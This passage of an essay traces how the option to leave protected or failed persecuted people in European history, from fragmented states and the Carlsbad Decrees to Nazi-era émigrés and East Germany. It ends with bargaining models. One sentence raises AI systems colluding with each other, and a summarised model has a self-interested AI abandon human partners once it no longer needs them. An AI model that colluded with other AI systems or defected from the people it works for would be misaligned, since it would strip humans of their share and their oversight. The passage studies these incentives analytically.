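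The Reformation then divided this market along religious lines. Two universities are counted as linked if at least one scholar taught at both. Between 1450 and 1522, almost 28% of links joined a university that would stay Catholic to one that would turn Protestant. Only about 6% of links crossed this divide between 1598 and 1684, and about 4% did in the following century. Of the 1,027 professors who taught at more than one university between 1598 and 1684, just 25 taught at both Catholic and Protestant ones. Distance and language explain part of the divide, but in a simulation where religion plays no role, about 46% of links cross it.

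The religious split meant that a Protestant in trouble with a Catholic king could find other rulers who would gladly take his side, but it also closed half of Europe's universities to him. The split may also help to explain Mokyr's figures. The people least likely to die abroad in his sample were those born between 1600 and 1650, who worked while the Catholic and Protestant academic worlds were drifting apart. Some of them may have stayed at home because they had fewer places to go, rather than because home had become safer.

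### Scholars whom war and plague drove out

Becker, de la Croix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Fragmentation, Forced Mobility, and Knowledge Accumulation in Europe before 1800* that Europe's troubles may have done some good by forcing scholars to move. They use a larger version of the same database, covering more than 60,000 professors. Only about 7% changed institution, and those who did published far more. Since good scholars may simply get more offers, the team looked at moves that followed a battle or an outbreak of plague within 20 kilometres, or a new ruler. The Jesuit polymath Athanasius Kircher, for example, fled Würzburg when Protestant forces took it in 1631, and did his best-known work in Rome.

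They report that forced movers were about 40% more productive, but their calculation gives the average gain for all scholars near a battle, including the many who stayed put. A nearby battle raised a scholar's moves slightly, by 0.055 on a logarithmic scale, and each unit on that scale raised his score on a productivity index by 9.229. The average score was 1.261, so exposure to a battle raised expected productivity by 0.055 × 9.229 / 1.261, or about 40%.

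The calculation rests on the strong assumption that battles, plagues and new rulers affected a scholar's work only by making him move. A new king might also bring new patronage, and a scholar with a long career has more years both to live through a plague and to publish. The team partly addresses these problems by following individual scholars from decade to decade. Those who moved after their first shock published more in later decades than those who stayed, and they had not moved unusually often before it.

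A more dramatic claim is that the Scientific Revolution would have come centuries later without these shocks. It rests on a model in which a young scholar learns from one older scholar at each post he holds, and ends up with the best of what he has learned. If he holds *n* posts, knowledge grows from one generation to the next by the factor

φ(*n*) = *n*^(1/α) × ℓ(time spent at each post)

The first term rises with *n*, because he meets more people and one of them may be brilliant. The second term is the share of a teacher's knowledge that he absorbs, and it falls as his stays get shorter. With the team's estimates, φ(2) is about 1.22, or 22% growth per generation if everybody holds two posts. But the team set φ(1) equal to 1, which assumes that knowledge doesn't grow if nobody moves. Any additional movement therefore appears to add a lot of knowledge, and the model attributes that gain to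 the shocks.

Becker and colleagues argue that fragmentation produced both the shocks and the places to go, though so far they have simulated a Europe without shocks, not one without borders. Their finding is about creativity, and it is uncomfortable for anyone who cares about protection, because scholars who lost their homes may have written better books. The data do not show whether those scholars would have chosen to lose their homes for the sake of better work.

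### Cities in divided regions

*Divided into progress!* (Cabello 2026) compares European cities between 1100 and 1900 by estimating how many notable intellectuals and artists each had per inhabitant. It also weights these people by the length of their Wikipedia pages. People who moved count partly in each place, so the astronomer Johannes Kepler counts in 1611 as half a person in Prague and half in Linz.

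He measures political fragmentation around each city, within distances of 100 to 500 kilometres, as one minus the sum of the squared shares of the area that each state holds. The measure is 1 − 1² = 0 if a single state holds the whole area, and 1 − 4 × (¼)² = 0.75 if four states hold a quarter each. He then tests whether fragmentation at one date predicts later creativity, allowing for the city's earlier creativity, population, location, language and country.

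Cities in more fragmented regions later had more religious diversity, more universities nearby and more creative people. The division of the wider region mattered, not that of a city's immediate surroundings. This makes sense if the benefit comes from having a system of states within reach.

Cabello gives two reasons why division might help creativity. One is that persecution fails when its victims can move to a neighbouring state. The other is that rulers and churches compete peacefully. Popes founded universities to win allies during the schism of 1378 to 1417, for example, and Columbus found a sponsor at the fifth attempt. In periods of religious peace, creativity grew faster in fragmented regions, which Cabello attributes to competition. In periods of religious conflict, it declined less there, which he attributes to failed persecution. Only the second pattern has much to do with protection,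 and it is indirect evidence, since a region could keep its famous writers while many obscure people suffered.

His maps of Jewish migration between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries show that many Jews born in Italy who moved stayed among the Italian states, and the same was true in Germany. Political division made exit easier because people could find shelter without leaving their region, its language or their trading partners.

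To get closer to cause and effect, Cabello uses what historians have called an accident of inheritance. A run of marriages and early deaths left the young Charles of Habsburg with Spain, the Low Countries, the Austrian lands and much of Italy, and he also became Holy Roman Emperor. Nobody had planned this, so the sudden drop in Europe's fragmentation was not a response to how creative or rebellious its cities were. This is the kind of event needed to address the problem of the unused threat, because it reduced the number of independent rulers for reasons unrelated to their tolerance. Creativity slowed after this drop in fragmentation.

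Unfortunately, Luther published his theses in 1517, just as Charles was coming into his inheritance, and Cabello himself traces the slowdown to religious conflict. Charles's power arguably made the conflict worse, because he could ban Protestantism over a wide area and send troops to enforce the ban. But a Europe of small states would have had a Reformation too, and probably religious wars, so we cannot use the experiment to work out how much of the slowdown came from the loss of fragmentation. The experiment also measures only creativity, not how many people Charles persecuted.

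*How the Popes Helped Luther* (Grzymala-Busse, 2024) finds that the Reformation arose and spread much more readily where territory was divided. Local rulers there had enough autonomy to shield reformers from the emperor and from rival princes, whereas a king with centralised power could more easily adopt or crush the new faith. This result concerns protection, though chiefly of a religious movement. It also shows that a dissident in a divided region might not need to leave if his own prince was willing to defy the emperor.

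### Borders as obstacles

Borders that stop a king's officers also hinder everyone else. Delabastita, Hoste and Maes (2026) find in *Political fragmentation and the spatial allocation of human capital* that borders were a serious obstacle to the very kind of people the argument depends on. They took notable academics, artists, clergy, inventors and merchants from a large database built on Wikipedia and Wikidata, and counted anyone born in one European region who died in another as a migrant. They then compared the flows between pairs of regions from 1500 to 1800, allowing for distance and population.

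Migration was on average 172% higher, or nearly three times as high, between two regions that belonged to the same realm. The gap widened from about 144% in the sixteenth century to about 200% in the eighteenth. Regions under one ruler may of course share a language and much else, so the team also looked at what happened when a border moved. They matched pairs of regions that came under a common ruler with similar pairs that stayed apart. The two groups had followed the same path beforehand. Migration between the newly united regions then rose by 43% after 25 years and by 91% after a century. (The paper's introduction dates the rise of about 40% to 50 years.)

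They also link these migrants to growth. Regions with 10% more notables had town populations about 2% larger, even after the team used migration patterns to account for notables' preference for prosperous places. The effect came from people with useful knowledge, while extra nobles, soldiers and statesmen had no effect on town population.

These findings weaken the claim that division made Europe's thinkers mobile. They suggest that people would have moved more in a united Europe, and that fragmentation kept talent away from places that could have used it. More movement within a realm is good for careers and probably for towns, but it doesn't protect a heretic from the realm's ruler. A painter who moved from Lyon to Paris for a commission was still subject to the king of France. A heretic needs a border between himself and his persecutor, though the same border makes it harder for him to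 earn a living on the other side. Delabastita and colleagues accept that fragmentation may have helped Europe as a whole while determining which parts of it prospered.

The widening gap could also explain the decline in Mokyr's percentages. If borders were harder to cross in the eighteenth century than in the sixteenth, fewer people would have died abroad, whether or not rulers had learned anything.

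### Wars and taxes

Rival states fight each other, so a fair account of how division affected Europeans has to include the people killed in their wars. Mokyr concedes that war at times wiped out whatever the states system had gained, and he rejects Gibbon's claim that modern European wars were temperate. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) alone refutes that claim. Becker and colleagues quote an estimate that China had at most a quarter as many wars as Europe.

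None of these studies subtracts war deaths from the benefits. The work on displaced scholars is furthest from doing so, since it treats battles as a cause of professors' moves. Peasants who lived near the same battlefields had no university posts to go to in Avignon or Rome, and they are not in the database. But political unity did not guarantee peace, as France's religious wars of the late sixteenth century took place within a single kingdom.

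Wars also required heavy taxes, but Britain prospered despite them. Perhaps voice restrained its government more than exit did, since Parliament had to agree to the taxes and represented many of the people who paid them. British thinkers in Mokyr's sample also moved an average of 3.46 times, slightly less than the overall average of 3.72. These averages don't show whether they stayed because they could have left and the government knew it, or because they had little to run from.

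## How exit has been closed

People have lost the option to leave in at least five ways. Rival powers can merge, or they can agree to turn away each other's fugitives. A ruler can forbid his subjects to leave. Sometimes people are free to go but no other country will admit them. And a government can pursue its critics in the country that took them in.

### The powers merge

When one state has absorbed its neighbours, a dissident can travel for weeks and still be within reach of its officers. A single state ruled China for much of its history, but none has ruled all of western Europe since Rome. In the 1990s, the geographer Jared Diamond popularised one explanation, that mountains, dense forests and a jagged coastline divided Europe into regions that were hard to conquer. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. A third of China's traditional farming territory lies above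 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe.

*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tests Diamond's explanation with a computer simulation. It divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, or about a day's walk. For each hexagon, it estimates how rough the ground was, how extreme the climate was and how much grain the land could yield. The simulation starts in 1000 BCE, with every hexagon a separate state, and runs in five-year steps until 1500 CE.

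In each step, some hexagons come into conflict with a neighbour. Fertile ones do so more often, because they are more tempting to conquer. If the two hexagons belong to different states, a war follows, and state A wins it with probability

[A / (A + B)] × [1 / (1 + *d*)]

Here A and B are the total yields of the two states, and *d* measures how much the terrain and climate hinder an army where the states meet. If A is 30 and B is 10, the larger state wins three wars in four on easy ground, where *d* is 0. For ground rougher than nine tenths of all hexagons, the team set *d* at 2, which divides both states' chances of winning by three. The larger state then wins one war in four, the smaller state wins one in twelve, and the remaining two thirds of wars change nothing.

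The winner takes only the disputed hexagon, but the extra grain makes its next victory a little more likely. Hexagons on a state's border can also break away, more often where the ground is rough or the border is long. Because chance decides the wars, the team ran the whole simulation 30 times.

Unity here is one minus the fragmentation measure Cabello uses, so it is 1 if a single state holds a whole region and 0.2 if five equal states share it. China passes 0.5 after about 300 steps, or around 500 CE, and is close to 1 by the end. Europe is still at about 0.2 in 1500.

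The team then removed parts of the geography to see which ones mattered. With the same yield everywhere, the results hardly changed. Without obstacles of terrain, climate or sea, Europe still unified later than China, but an empire from eastern Europe eventually conquered the west. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the team removed both the obstacles and the differences in yield. The location of China's mountains also matters more than their number. They lie mostly in the south and west, away from the northern plain, whereas the Alps and Pyrenees separate several European heartlands of similar size.

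The simulation shows that a region can lose all its refuges without anybody intending it. A state with a slightly better heartland wins slightly more often, and its gains accumulate until there is no other state to flee to. The simulation cannot show that geography decided the actual outcome, because its rulers have no religion, make no alliances and never plan a campaign. No Mongol Empire appears in it either, and states in Africa and the Americas grow faster than they really did.

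Some powers also worked to keep others divided. Grzymala-Busse, the political scientist who linked the spread of the Reformation to divided territory, argues that medieval popes deliberately fragmented the Holy Roman Empire. Its emperors were trying to control both northern Italy and Sicily, which would have surrounded the pope's lands. The popes excommunicated emperors, encouraged nobles to desert them, and paid for wars and proclaimed crusades against them. Innocent IV sold the English king Henry III the right to invade Sicily for 90,000 pounds. Henry failed to pay, so the papacy turned to Charles of Anjou, and the ruling Hohenstaufen dynasty ended in 1268.

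To test the argument, Grzymala-Busse divided western Christian Europe into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres. She counted the state borders that crossed each square between 1000 and 1800, and the conflicts there that popes led, funded or directed. Between 1000 and 1350, squares with more papal conflict became more divided, even after she allowed for the growth of towns, parliaments and self-governing communes. In the early modern period, the link disappeared once she accounted for which areas had turned Protestant.

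Grzymala-Busse argues that popes mainly targeted the ruler they feared most, not rulers who were already weak, and that the Empire broke up after their campaigns intensified rather than before. Popes left England largely alone and helped the French kings, and both kingdoms became more centralised. This is reasonable evidence that popes meant to divide the Empire, but they did not choose their targets at random, so it is hard to say how much of the division they caused.

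The two explanations can fit together. The simulation produces a Europe of medium-sized states without including a pope, and papal policy helps explain why Germany and Italy fragmented much further.

The popes kept Europe's rulers divided to protect themselves, but they wanted all of those rulers to punish the same heresies. They did not side with refugees, and in the 1230s the papacy blessed a crusade against German peasants who refused to pay the church tithe.

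### The powers agree

In March 1819 a student murdered August von Kotzebue, a conservative German playwright. Prince Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, used the murder as a pretext to act against liberals and nationalists throughout the German Confederation, a league of 39 states. That August, ministers from Austria, Prussia, Saxony, Hesse and seven other governments met in the Bohemian town of Carlsbad, according to *Carlsbad Decrees* in German History in Documents and Images. The laws they drafted took effect in September.

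Each government promised to dismiss teachers who spread "harmful doctrines hostile to public order", and a dismissed teacher was barred from public institutions of learning in all the other states (*Carlsbad Resolutions*, 1906, translation reprinted by the Hanover Historical Texts Project). No university could admit a student whom another had expelled at the prompting of the government's agent, or one who had left early to avoid expulsion. If the Confederation's assembly, the Diet, suppressed a newspaper, its editor could not run a similar one in any member state for five years.

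The new laws put joint suppression into writing. A professor whom Prussia dismissed under them could still cross the border, but he could not lawfully accept offers like those Wolff received from Leipzig and Marburg.

The drafters also tried to stop members from cheating by making each state answerable to the whole Confederation for anything printed under its supervision that attacked another member. A prince who sheltered a troublesome editor now risked a quarrel with all the others. J. H. Robinson, who edited the translation, notes that the Diet ratified the laws reluctantly, under Austrian influence. Many of the smaller states were in much the same position as Gibbon's dependent kings.

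The agreement covered only its members. Prussia dismissed the theologian Wilhelm de Wette from his chair in Berlin in 1819 because he had written a letter of sympathy to the murderer's mother. He spent the next few years in Weimar without a university post. In 1822 he became a professor in Basel, which was Swiss and therefore outside the German Confederation.

The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Carlsbad Decrees* (2025) records that the laws stayed in force until 1848, but the governments' unity may have weakened sooner. In 1837 the king of Hanover dismissed seven professors at Göttingen for protesting when he set aside the constitution. Within a year Tübingen, in the member state of Württemberg, had hired one of them, the orientalist Heinrich Ewald. The ban on rehiring dismissed professors may not strictly have applied, because the seven had lost their posts over a political protest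 rather than their teaching. Still, a government committed to the purpose of the decrees would be unlikely to hire him.

### The ruler forbids departure

A ruler who cannot persuade his neighbours to turn people away can try to stop his subjects from leaving. Louis XIV tried this with the Huguenots, and Philip II of Spain had earlier placed a narrower restriction on students.

The authorities discovered a circle of Protestants in Valladolid, Spain, in the late 1550s. In 1559 the Crown of Castile banned its subjects from studying at foreign universities, except those in Rome, Bologna, Naples and Coimbra, all safely Catholic. The ban reached Aragon in 1568. In *The Cost of Orthodoxy* (2024), the political scientists Cox and Figueroa collect several estimates of its effect. In one sample of 228 Spanish scientific authors from the early sixteenth century, a quarter had studied abroad, but after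 1560 hardly any did. Cox and Figueroa's own sample shows a smaller fall. Among authors who had attended a Spanish university, 9.3% of those who came of age before 1559 had also visited a foreign one, compared with 1.6% of those who came of age later.

The ban was part of a wider campaign by the crown and the Inquisition, the church court that pursued heresy. The authorities burned fourteen people in Valladolid, published a longer list of forbidden books and threatened to execute anyone who owned a book on it. The number of Inquisition trials had doubled over twenty years, reaching more than 1,000 a year around 1559.

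Cox and Figueroa also measured some of the silence that the life stories of famous rebels miss. They took 411 Spanish authors whose movements are fully known from a national biographical dictionary. For each year of each author's life, they recorded whether the author was teaching a close pupil, learning from a mentor, working with a collaborator, or taking part in an intellectual circle. The share of authors with such contacts had been rising for sixty years, but around 1559 it fell by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly half, and then kept declining. When they repeated the test with 150 other dates, the largest drop came at 1561.

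They also compared the books published in eight European regions between 1470 and 1700. The share of books on science, medicine, mathematics and related subjects was on average 3.2 percentage points lower where the Inquisition was active. This is a big effect, because such books made up only 4.8% of the total. The share of literary works barely changed, which helps explain how Spain could have a golden age of drama and painting while its science declined.

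Some historians doubt that the Inquisition did so much harm. They point out that it punished few scientists severely, ignored most scientific theories and struggled to enforce its book bans. Cox and Figueroa accept much of this, but argue that scholars became cautious because nobody knew where the limits were and the Inquisition relied on a large network of lay informers. One contemporary wrote in 1559 that "one should think carefully before writing books".

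The campaign fits this explanation well, but it does not isolate the effect of closing the exit. The study ban, the book list and the trials came at almost the same time, so the scholars might have withdrawn from one another even if they could still have studied in Paris. The ban mainly cut Spaniards off from the places where they might have learned to disagree, and some kinds of departure remained possible.

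Landlords had more to lose than the Spanish crown did when people left, because their income depended on the people who worked their land. Montesquieu and Kant expected fear of loss to make rulers gentler. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar explained why it could do the opposite. He imagined a country where land is plentiful, workers are scarce and peasants are free to move. A landlord who charges three sacks of grain in rent will lose his tenants to a landlord who charges two, who will lose them to another who charges one. Since the peasants can also farm empty land for themselves, rents fall towards nothing. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do not work cannot all exist together.

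Landowners who control the state can stop peasants from leaving by abolishing their freedom. They have a motive to do so because the peasants are valuable to them and have good options elsewhere.

Domar was thinking mainly of Russia. A law code of 1497 allowed peasants to leave their landlords only during the two weeks around St George's Day in late November, after the harvest, and only if they paid a fee. From the 1580s the government suspended even this right in certain years, and later in every year. For a long time, a landlord could reclaim a runaway only within a fixed number of years.

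The owners of great estates needed workers, so they took in runaways and hid them until that time limit expired. Lesser landowners, who owed the tsar military service and had few peasants to spare, repeatedly petitioned him to stop this. The law code of 1649 granted their request by abolishing the time limit. A landlord could now reclaim a fugitive and his family however long ago they had fled, and anyone who harboured them had to pay ten roubles a year.

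Before 1649, rivalry among landlords had protected Russian peasants much as rivalry among princes protected Valla and Wolff. The landlords who were losing the competition asked the state to end it. The tsar had power over all of them, so joint suppression was easier to enforce than in the German Confederation, where each government had to police its neighbours. Enforcement was still imperfect, and peasants went on fleeing to the southern frontier, where the Don Cossacks traditionally refused to hand anyone back.

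Scarce labour does not always lead to bondage. The Black Death made workers scarce in western Europe too, but serfdom in England faded over the following century and a half. Domar acknowledged that his economic argument could not explain such cases without politics. English landlords also tried to hold down wages and keep workers in place by law, but they kept bidding against one another for workers, and no government made them stop. Those who fear losing people can therefore either treat them better or stop them from leaving, and much depends on whether the rivals can act together.

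### No refuge admits the person

For most of the 1930s, the Nazi government wanted Jews to leave Germany. It did not formally ban emigration until October 1941, although it used a "flight tax" to seize the property of those who left. For many, the harder problem was finding a country that would let them in. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss the refugees. Nearly all expressed sympathy but declined to take many more.

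These governments had signed no pact like the one at Carlsbad, but most of their countries had high unemployment, strict immigration limits and plenty of voters or officials who disliked Jews. Each government could also fear that if it was generous, everyone the others refused would come to it. Even without coordination, shared motives like these can cancel the advantage of having many states to try, as a treaty can.

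Some people still got out. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) traces 1,370 academics of Jewish origin whom the Nazis dismissed from German universities and research institutes, most of them under a law of April 1933. By January 1939, 74% of these academics had emigrated, compared with 31% of all German Jews. By January 1945, the figures were 81% and 51%. The Nazis murdered about 6% of the academics, directly or indirectly.

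The comparison does not isolate the effect of a university post. Academics probably had more money and connections than most German Jews, 82% of them knew a foreign language, and many were dismissed early, which gave them a reason to leave. But foreign institutions also wanted what they had to offer. The United States had taken in 473 of them by 1945 and Britain 246, and large numbers worked at some point in Cambridge, Istanbul or Oxford. American law helped by exempting many professors from the immigration quotas.

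Even for scholars, admission depended on whom they knew. The mathematician Richard Courant left Göttingen in 1933, spent a year in Cambridge and moved to New York University. From there he wrote letters for former colleagues and found posts for several. In one study, having ten more colleagues in the same subject and city who had left Germany by the start of 1935 raised an academic's chance of emigrating by 1939 by about five percentage points.

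Well-connected people might have escaped anyway, so the team looked for contacts who had left early for reasons unrelated to the person they later helped. The 1933 law exempted some Jewish academics at first, and those without an exemption lost their jobs sooner and tended to leave sooner. The team used these early dismissals among an academic's colleagues to predict how many contacts he had abroad, and got a very similar estimate. An early émigré in Britain or the United States made a colleague more likely to go to one of those countries and less likely to go anywhere else.

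Contacts mattered more in the humanities and social sciences than in natural science and medicine, probably because a foreign university could judge a chemist from his publications but needed someone it trusted to vouch for a philosopher. Recent colleagues helped about twice as much as earlier ones. Relatives who left early had a somewhat smaller effect, and neighbours who left early had none, at least for academics.

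Those who had already left helped others follow. This was an unfair way to decide who would live, because a shopkeeper in danger needed a visa as badly as a professor did but had no foreign university trying to hire him.

Even people with a job offer abroad could run out of time to escape. The Nazis deported the economist Robert Liefmann, of the University of Freiburg, to an internment camp in southern France. He died of ill health when he was about to take up a post at New York University.

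### The power reaches abroad

Governments sometimes pursue critics who have left the country, a practice researchers call transnational repression. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, report that governments carried out 126 direct, physical acts of this kind in 2025, including assassinations, assaults, abductions, detentions and deportations. Their database for the American organisation Freedom House contains 1,375 such acts since 2014. At least 54 governments were responsible, more than a quarter of the world's governments, and six of them were new to the list in 2025. According to a Freedom House press release, the acts took place in 107 countries.

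Most actions against refugees in 2025 were more bureaucratic than the familiar image of assassins sent from abroad. Detentions (49) and unlawful deportations (48) made up 77% of the total. These usually require help from the host country's police or immigration officers, so the countries where refugees sought safety have often helped act against them.

In February 2025, for example, Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whom the Chinese government persecutes, and these men had spent over ten years in Thai immigration detention. Other countries had offered to take them. A Thai deputy foreign minister said that sending them back helped Thailand avoid "retaliation from China". Gibbon thought that kings who depended on Rome would hand over fugitives for a similar reason. The Thai government may also have been thinking of Chinese investment.

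The governments of Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania cooperate for a different reason, which is that each has opponents it wants back. Kenya's foreign minister admitted in May 2025 that Kenyan police had helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi the previous November. Besigye is now on trial for treason in Uganda. In July 2025, a Kenyan activist who had criticised his country's security forces disappeared for a time in Tanzania. Governments can jointly suppress opponents in this way without a treaty, as long as each expects the others to return the favour.

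A government can reach much further through Interpol, which helps police forces in 196 member countries share information. A member can ask Interpol to circulate a "Red Notice", a request for police elsewhere to find and arrest a wanted person. Interpol's rules forbid political uses, but a team of 45 people has to check more than 10,000 notices a year, and it generally presumes that a member's accusations are reasonable. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan link 11 of the acts in 2025 to Interpol. In one case, El Salvador obtained notices against two human rights lawyers living in Spain. The lawyers faced extradition proceedings before Interpol cancelled the notices and, in 2026, Spain granted them asylum.

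Technology also makes distance less protective. The Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* quotes a finding that at least 74 countries contracted with private companies for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. Not all of them used it on exiles, but a government that can read an exile's messages can find out who at home still talks to him and punish them, as Louis XIV punished Bayle's brother.

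The database leaves out threats to relatives, online harassment and spying, and it can include only acts that somebody reported. A total of 126 acts in a year is small compared with the number of political exiles in the world, but even a complete count would be a poor guide to the damage, because one abduction can persuade thousands of others to keep quiet. A low count of attacks, like a low count of refugees, could mean either that people are safe or that they have been silenced.

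### East Germany and the return of voice

Hirschman argued in 1970 that exit weakens protest by drawing away the people most likely to complain. If so, closing exit might at least leave a country with more people willing to speak up.

Hirschman had seen this problem firsthand. In a preface quoted by Heins (2020), he recalled that most young Jews, himself included, left Germany soon after Hitler took power, and that the community they left behind was severely weakened. He did not think protest could have worked even if they had stayed, but he suspected that his book had grown out of "a carefully repressed sense of guilt".

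East Germany, the communist state founded in 1949, seemed at first to support his view. About 2.7 million people, from a population of roughly 18 million, left for West Germany before August 1961. Many were young and skilled, and many crossed through Berlin, where the border was still open. The departures hurt the economy, but they also removed people who might have organised an opposition. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, treated East Germany as a state whose existence emigration had threatened. A government in that position can try to make staying more attractive, for instance with better public services, but the East German government built a wall to stop people leaving.

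For most of the next 28 years, the Wall led to little protest. The police who guarded the border also watched for dissent, and people who could not leave had less to threaten the government with. A formal model by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach helps explain why. In his model, leaders can prevent a costly exit by changing their policy, and voice gives members a share of what everyone gains by avoiding it. If nobody can leave, voice loses that source of bargaining power. West Germany also paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners, which was a mercy to them but took many determined critics out of East Germany.

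In East Germany in 1989, exit and voice grew together. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September, and tens of thousands left that way. Others crowded into West German embassies in Prague and elsewhere. In Leipzig, people who wanted to emigrate had been chanting "We want out". Other demonstrators began to answer, "We're staying here". About 70,000 people marched there on 9 October, and the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

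Hirschman (1993) revisited his theory after these events. He had treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, so that more of one meant less of the other, but in East Germany private departures and public protest had combined to bring down the government. He suggested that the sight of so many people leaving had alarmed loyal citizens who had no wish to go, and finally moved them to speak. The exodus also showed that the government was losing control. Trainloads of refugees on West German television were a much stronger signal of this than a family slipping away through Berlin in the 1950s had been.

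This revises Hirschman's earlier view without reversing it. Departures remove potential protesters but also inform and anger those who remain, so the effect on protest depends on which is stronger at the time. In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff (2006) made this interaction central to his explanation of the revolution. When critics leave steadily in small numbers, they may only weaken the opposition. A sudden, visible mass departure can start one, though if it continued long enough, few people would be left to protest.

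The East German case doesn't show how much of the outcome was due to exit, because Soviet policy had also changed. Soviet tanks crushed a workers' revolt against the government in June 1953, even though the border in Berlin was open. In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, kept his troops in their barracks.

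## Bargaining models of what an option to leave is worth

Historical cases show that exit helped some people and failed others, but not how much the option to leave was worth. Bargaining theory provides a way to calculate that value in simple invented cases.

Suppose a printer produces goods worth 100 a year under ruler A and needs 40 to live. If she cannot leave, A can take 60. Across the border, her work would be worth 90 a year to ruler B, but moving would cost her the equivalent of 15 a year. B would gain by offering her anything up to 90, which would leave her with 75 after the cost of moving. To keep her, A must therefore let her have at least 75 and can take no more than 25. The 75 is her outside option, the best she can get by leaving.

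The printer gains at least 35 a year without going anywhere. She might get more than 75 if she bargains well, since she and A still have 25 to divide. If *b* is what the best rival ruler could get from her and *m* is the cost of moving, then

her minimum income = max(40, *b* − *m*)

If moving cost 50 instead of 15, this minimum would fall to 40 and B's offer would be useless to her. So A profits from making departure more expensive. Each 1 he adds to the cost of moving, up to 35 in all, lets him take another 1 from her.

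If A and B agree to turn away each other's printers, her income returns to 40 and A again takes 60. B has a reason to join the pact if he has his own printers to keep. A third ruler who could get 80 from her would have made no difference while B was offering more. But if that ruler stays out of the pact, the printer can still count on 80 − 15 = 65.

### When a pact among rulers can hold

A ruler in such a pact can gain by secretly offering a little more than the others. Economists have studied the same temptation among firms that keep prices high without a written agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives a simple condition for such an arrangement to survive.

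Suppose ten identical rulers have 100 printers each, and this time moving is free. While the pact lasts, each ruler takes 60 a year from each printer, or 6,000 in total. A ruler who offers the printers slightly more than 40 attracts all 1,000 of them and takes almost 60,000, but only for one year. After that the pact ends, the rulers bid against one another, and the printers keep everything they produce.

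A ruler therefore compares 60,000 now with 6,000 every year. The answer depends on his discount factor, δ, which is the value he puts today on receiving 1 next year. Receiving 6,000 now and every year afterwards is worth 6,000 / (1 − δ) to him. If *n* rulers together take a total of π a year, each is willing to keep to the pact when

(π / *n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold is 0.5 for two rulers and 0.9 for ten. Cheating is more tempting when there are more rulers, because each has a smaller share to lose and can win more printers from the others.

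The condition is fairly easy to meet. If δ reflects only the interest rate, the pact can hold at any rate up to 1/(*n* − 1), which is 100% a year for two rulers, about 11% for ten, and about 7% for the fifteen states that Gibbon counted. At 5%, as many as 21 rulers could keep the pact. If they could detect and punish cheating within a day instead of a year, the same 5% would allow more than 7,000. AI systems could react to one another at least that quickly, though only experiments can show whether they collude in practice.

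The calculation assumes that the rulers are identical and expect to deal with one another indefinitely. It also assumes that they notice cheating as soon as it has happened, that a ruler who cheats can take in everybody, and that no new ruler appears. Ivaldi and colleagues relax several of these assumptions for a pair of firms. In the basic case, the two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep colluding.

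- If a cheat can profit for five years before the other side reacts, the threshold rises to 0.87.
- If there is an even chance each year that a newcomer arrives and competes all the profits away for that year, it rises to 0.67.
- If trade fails altogether in one year out of five, and neither side can tell a bad year from cheating, it rises to 0.63. If bad years are more common than good ones, no such pact can last.
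- If one partner has only a tenth of the market, that partner needs a discount factor of 0.9.

The last case fits some of the historical refuges. A ruler with few subjects loses little if a pact collapses and can gain a lot from newcomers. The Elector of Brandenburg was in this position when he invited the Huguenots into his half-empty towns.

Even when the condition holds, the rulers may compete rather than reach a pact. Ivaldi and colleagues note that theory is little help in predicting which outcome a given industry will reach. Rulers can also use methods that firms lack. The tsar enforced the pact among Russia's landlords, so they did not need to be patient.

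### What AIs would bid for human help

Both rulers in the printer's story wanted what she could make. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, published by the philosopher Aydin Mohseni in November 2026, models what happens when the stronger party needs the weaker one less and less. In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share *x* and the AI keeps 1 − *x*. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it can produce without human cooperation. Today's systems still rely on people for chips, electricity and repairs, so θ is well below 1.

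Suppose the AI cares only about its own goal. If it cooperates with humans, it runs at full productivity on the resources it keeps, and produces 1 − *x* of its maximum. If it does without them, it keeps all the resources but produces only θ. It therefore prefers to cooperate only if

1 − *x* > θ, which means *x* < 1 − θ

The AI's capability does not appear in this condition because it multiplies the AI's output by the same factor with or without human help. An AI that became a thousand times more capable but depended on people as much as before would still give up the same share to keep them.

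Mohseni judges whether a share is good for humans by comparing their payoff with what it was before AI. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the human share of resources and *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans held all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI technology raises *s*, so humans can reach the same payoff with a baseline share of 1/*s*. If *s* is 5, the baseline share is 0.2.

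Bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it ends up with if bargaining fails. That outcome may be worse than the baseline of what the party had before the two met. People who rejected an AI's terms, for example, would not return to their earlier position if the AI had meanwhile outbid them for land and energy.

Now suppose that two or more AIs want humanity as a partner, and humans can work with only one of them. The winner gives humans a share *x* and produces 1 − *x*, while each loser produces θ. The AIs keep raising their offers until winning is worth no more than losing, which happens when *x* = 1 − θ. If θ is 0.4, humans get a share of 0.6, three times their baseline, but if θ is 0.9, they get 0.1, half their baseline.

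The table compares this with the offer of a single AI that has all the bargaining power. That AI has to offer humans a share of only about 0.08, assuming they would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed.

| Independence θ | Human share with one AI | Human share when AIs bid | Human payoff when AIs bid (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
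| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
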